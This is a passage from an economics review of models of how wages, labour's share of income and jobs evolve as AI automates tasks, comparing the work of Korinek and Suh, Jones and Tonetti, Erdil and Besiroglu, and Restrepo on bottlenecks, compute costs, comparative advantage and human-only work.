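For the first five years, wages are indistinguishable in the two versions. With a ceiling, wages peak in year 9 and fall to their lowest level by year 17, three years before machines can do everything. Machines still can't do 7.5% of tasks at that point, but those tasks are too few to employ everyone. Output per worker after 20 years is 5.4 times its starting level with the ceiling, compared with 4.6 times with the long tail. However, owners of capital receive 93% of the output in the version with the ceiling.

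An endless supply of human tasks protects wages only if capital keeps growing. If capital stayed fixed at two units per worker, wages would reach the floor within eight years. Capital has to grow more than about 5.3% a year to prevent that permanently.

Korinek and Suh's simulations follow the same pattern. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three years. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of work but a long tail of other work remains. Wages collapse at first and start to grow again around year 9, once enough capital has built up.

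In one extension, AI also automates research, so better technology raises the wage floor and wages can grow again after a collapse. In another, workers differ in the hardest task they can do, so a long tail of hard tasks helps only those who can still work above the automation threshold. A shrinking group could then earn more and more while everyone else's wages fall to the floor.

### Whether human ability has a ceiling

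Korinek and Suh's argument for a ceiling is that the human brain does a finite amount of computing. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each brain, a tenth of Sharma's figure. Eight billion brains would then perform 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, about 400 times as much as all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. If the chips' total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match that of all human brains in six and a half years, or nine by Sharma's figure, though spending may not grow fast enough to sustain that rate.

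This shows that a ceiling exists, but only roughly how high it is. A machine may need far more compute than a brain for the same task because its methods are worse. It may also need less, since evolution may not have found the most efficient design.

Some observations support this too. The economist Benjamin Jones found that scientists and inventors made their great discoveries at a later age by the end of the twentieth century than at its start, probably because they had more to learn first. Larger teams can only partly make up for this, since their members have to explain things to each other. Chess players have trained with superhuman programs for two decades and remain far behind them. The evidence is much stronger for single skills than for work as a whole, where people can change what they do.

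### What bottlenecks do to output

People may also stay valuable because total output is limited by the work machines cannot do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, one divided by output equals the average, across all tasks, of one divided by the amount of each task done. Suppose people do one unit of every task, so output is 1. If machines then do unlimited amounts of half the tasks for free, those tasks add nothing to the average. It falls to 0.5, and output doubles. If the freed workers move to the other half, they do two units of each remaining task. The average falls to 0.25, and output reaches four times its original level.

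The first calculation follows *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) and assumes that workers whose tasks are automated don't move to the remaining tasks. The second follows Erdil and Besiroglu and assumes that they do. If *f* is the share of tasks left to people and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by a factor of *f* to the power −σ/(1 − σ) in the first case and −1/(1 − σ) in the second.

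| Tasks that become free | Workers stay, elasticity 0.5 | Workers move, elasticity 0.5 | Workers stay, elasticity 0.3 | Workers move, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 1.3× | 2.7× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× | 2.7× | 27× |
| 99% | 100× | 10,000× | 7.2× | 720× |

The choice of elasticity matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, based on a survey of many estimates, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Both apply to capital and labour as a whole, and single tasks are probably harder to substitute for one another. Evidence from computers supports a value below 1. The share of American business income going to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it.

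If workers do not switch tasks, automating all software would therefore add only about 2% to US output at an elasticity of 0.5. Automating all office and other cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of output, would add 50%, or 19% at an elasticity of 0.3. These gains look small because they assume that displaced workers do nothing else. Estimates that let those workers move to other tasks look large because they assume unlimited machines. If AI supplied only nine times as much of each task as people do now, output could rise to at most ten times its current level, even with everything automated.

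Bottlenecks protect wages as long as they last. In the example where half the tasks become free and workers move to the rest, output rises fourfold, and workers receive all of it because only their tasks still cost anything. At 99% automation, they would earn 10,000 times as much as before automation. When machines can do the last task as well, the wage falls back to 1. Wages would be highest just before this collapse, but only if the supply of machines were unlimited. With a limited supply, as in the toy example, wages start falling much earlier.

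Workers who cannot move face a different risk, that jobs could run out while the people who still have one are well paid. An employer can fill a job without people only when machines can do all of its core tasks. If every job has 20 core tasks and machines can do a random 99% of all tasks, 18% of jobs still need a person (1 − 0.99²⁰). At 99.9%, only 2% do. In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), total labour income and the number of jobs held by people shrink at the same rate near full automation, so average pay in the remaining jobs need not fall.

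### When the last tasks fall

Jones and Tonetti consider what happens if 5% of tasks always need people, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, unlimited automation of the rest would raise output about 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which they assume is about 0.5% a year. If machines could eventually do those tasks too, growth would explode.

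In their simulations, if machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above the present trend. The path looks the same for about 75 years whether or not 3% of tasks stay human. If all machines instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

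The slow path rests on shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation were half as high, machines' estimated lead over people in yearly improvement would shrink from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. But other work also suggests that the gains come late. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, because until then people still have to decide, for example, which hypothesis to test.

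Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, is about as likely as not by the end of the century. They give three reasons. AI could do research, and each round of new ideas would pay for more AI researchers. The number of AI workers could grow very fast even without new ideas. And a quick burst of automation could lift output many times over, even if growth then slowed.

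The second argument depends on the price of compute. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a year of that compute costs about $15,000 at the prices Erdil and Besiroglu used. Growth would then pass 30% a year if the economy invested at least a fifth of its output, which rich countries have often done. If replacing a worker takes ten times as much compute, the economy would have to invest all of its output, which is impossible. If prices halve every 2.5 years, as the review assumes, that obstacle would disappear after about eight years.

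### Wages tied to the cost of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what level wages eventually reach once machines can do everything and compute keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Growing food, producing energy and doing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, literature and crafts may be supplementary, since people value them but could get by with a fixed amount.

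He proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. If people alone did one essential task, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else multiplied, and moving some compute to it would soon be worthwhile. Machines may permanently leave some supplementary work to people.

Once machines do all the bottleneck work, a worker's labor is worth the compute it saves. Nobody would pay a translator more than it costs to run an equally good machine. Pay for supplementary work has the same limit, since restaurants would replace waiters who earned more than the cost of the compute to do their jobs. At Erdil and Besiroglu's prices, an hour of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second costs $1.70. Restrepo cites a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for the brain, which would cost $17 to $1,700 an hour. The cost should fall as chips improve, but in his model it does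 not fall to zero, because compute always has other valuable uses.

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh doesn't contradict this, because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo's has no computing, whereas workers in the toy example start with a wage of 1.78 because machines already make them scarce. Their wage then falls to 1, the wage without machines, which is also the minimum that Restrepo's proof guarantees. The proof imagines a group of workers who leave the AI economy and produce the way they did before AGI. They would earn their old wage only if they did not need land or energy that the AI economy has made more expensive.

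In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income goes to zero. It cannot exceed people's share of all the computing in the economy, including the computing done by brains. He cites an estimate that computing could reach 10⁵⁴ FLOP per second in the long run, but silicon chips at their efficiency limit, using the Sun's entire energy output, would reach only about 10⁴¹.

Labour could keep a much larger share of income if compute were less abundant. If chips at that limit ran on a tenth of today's energy use, they would supply about five brain-equivalents per person by Sharma's central estimate, and labour could still earn up to a sixth of all income. By the highest estimate of the brain's computing power, labour's share could reach two thirds. With a thousand times more energy, about as much as the planet could bear, labour's maximum share under the central estimate would fall to a five-thousandth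 of all income.

Scarce compute also makes the transition gentler. If AI systems can do a task long before there are enough chips to do it cheaply, workers move out gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If chips are plentiful and each new method is put to use at once, pay can drop suddenly for people whose last remaining task it automates. The 30% rise in GPU rental prices in 2026 suggests that chips are currently scarce, but it is little evidence about jobs that AI still cannot do at all.

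### Comparative advantage

An old argument that people would keep working comes from the theory of trade. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or teach 20 lessons in an hour, and a person can write one report or teach one lesson. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to teach one lesson, it could write five reports, while the person could write only one. So if machine time is limited, everyone gains when the person teaches.

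This argument implies that people would still have work, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. Once there are enough machines for some of them to teach as well, a lesson is worth the machine time it takes, a twentieth of an hour. If an hour of machine time costs $2, the person earns 10 cents an hour, and if it costs $400, the person earns $20. Restrepo points out that the theory does not require both sides to specialise. A large economy trading with a small one often makes both goods and sets the price, and AI would be the large economy.

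Scarce compute strengthens the argument that comparative advantage will preserve human work, but scarce energy or land can defeat it, because people need both to live. On American farms, the number of horses and mules fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was no longer worth its feed and pasture. People have votes, savings and legal rights, so they need not share the horses' fate, but these protections don't come from comparative advantage.

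### New tasks

Past automation eliminated some work but also created new work. The economist David Autor and his colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940. On this view, the tail of human tasks is long because people keep adding new ones.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old skills. A "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what the output should be, types a request, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. People did each of those things long before AI. A system that could do all the small tasks that make up jobs could do any new combination of them immediately. Earlier machines could do only a few things each, so it usually took years to automate a new job.

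Some tasks may be new in a deeper sense, and people might use AI to make themselves more capable. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham starts out hoping for this but ends up doubtful. If people earned high wages for ever harder tasks, those wages would create an incentive to automate the tasks. Korinek and Suh's model leaves out this response because its threshold rises at a fixed pace, so its long-tail case is probably too favourable to workers.

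A shortage of compute gives people more time in new jobs. When AI suddenly becomes able to do a set of tasks, people keep doing them until there are enough chips. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, wages fall while the chips accumulate and recover once everyone has moved to other work. A fixed supply of energy or minerals has the opposite effect, because the shortage limits investment, which can no longer keep up with automation. If these resources receive a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years and lose their advantage after 25, even if some tasks always remain that only people can do.

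### Work that people want people to do

The last argument is that customers care who does some kinds of work. Crowds watch human chess champions although a phone could beat them. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They find that if there is enough of it, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything.

How much human-only work is enough depends on what people spend on it. Suppose that in the toy example with a ceiling, buyers always spend 10% of all income on work that must be human. After 20 years, output is 5.4 times as high, and wages are 81% of their starting level instead of 56%. A little over two years later, wages pass their starting level and keep rising with the economy. Labour's share of income has fallen from two thirds to a tenth, but by then the economy has grown enough to make up for it. Of the three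 arguments, this is the only one in which wages follow output after full automation.

The best reply is that people may stop preferring human workers once machines are much better. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman medical system because it lacked a human touch. Korinek and Suh similarly argue that leaving verdicts to people would become hard to defend if AI judges were demonstrably fairer. Robots might also become so lifelike that customers could not tell them from people.

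These replies work best where people want a result, such as a cure or a fair verdict. They work less well where the person doing the work is part of what people want, as with a friend's company or a football match. In elections, too, citizens may care that someone answerable to them makes the decision. Care work probably involves both, since a patient wants the right medicine and may also want somebody to sit with them. In an earlier draft of his paper, Restrepo suggests that imitating human warmth might take so much compute that people would keep doing care and therapy. Scarce compute would keep those jobs human for longer, but his cap on wages would still apply.

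Governments could also reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh calculate how much output would be lost by slowing automation just enough to maximize wage growth. In their 20-year scenario, the limits take effect after year 14 and reduce output only slightly at first, but the economy eventually loses almost all of the output it could have had. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that countries would keep such limits for decades. Britain banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of textile machinery during the eighteenth century, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

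Demand for human work also depends on who has money. If the income from chips, land and energy went to a few owners, they would buy only a limited amount of human work, because each can listen to only so many musicians and needs only so many hours of care in a day. Shortages of land or energy would push more income towards whoever owns them. If ownership of these assets, or the income from them, were widely shared, billions of people could pay each other for lessons, meals and company.
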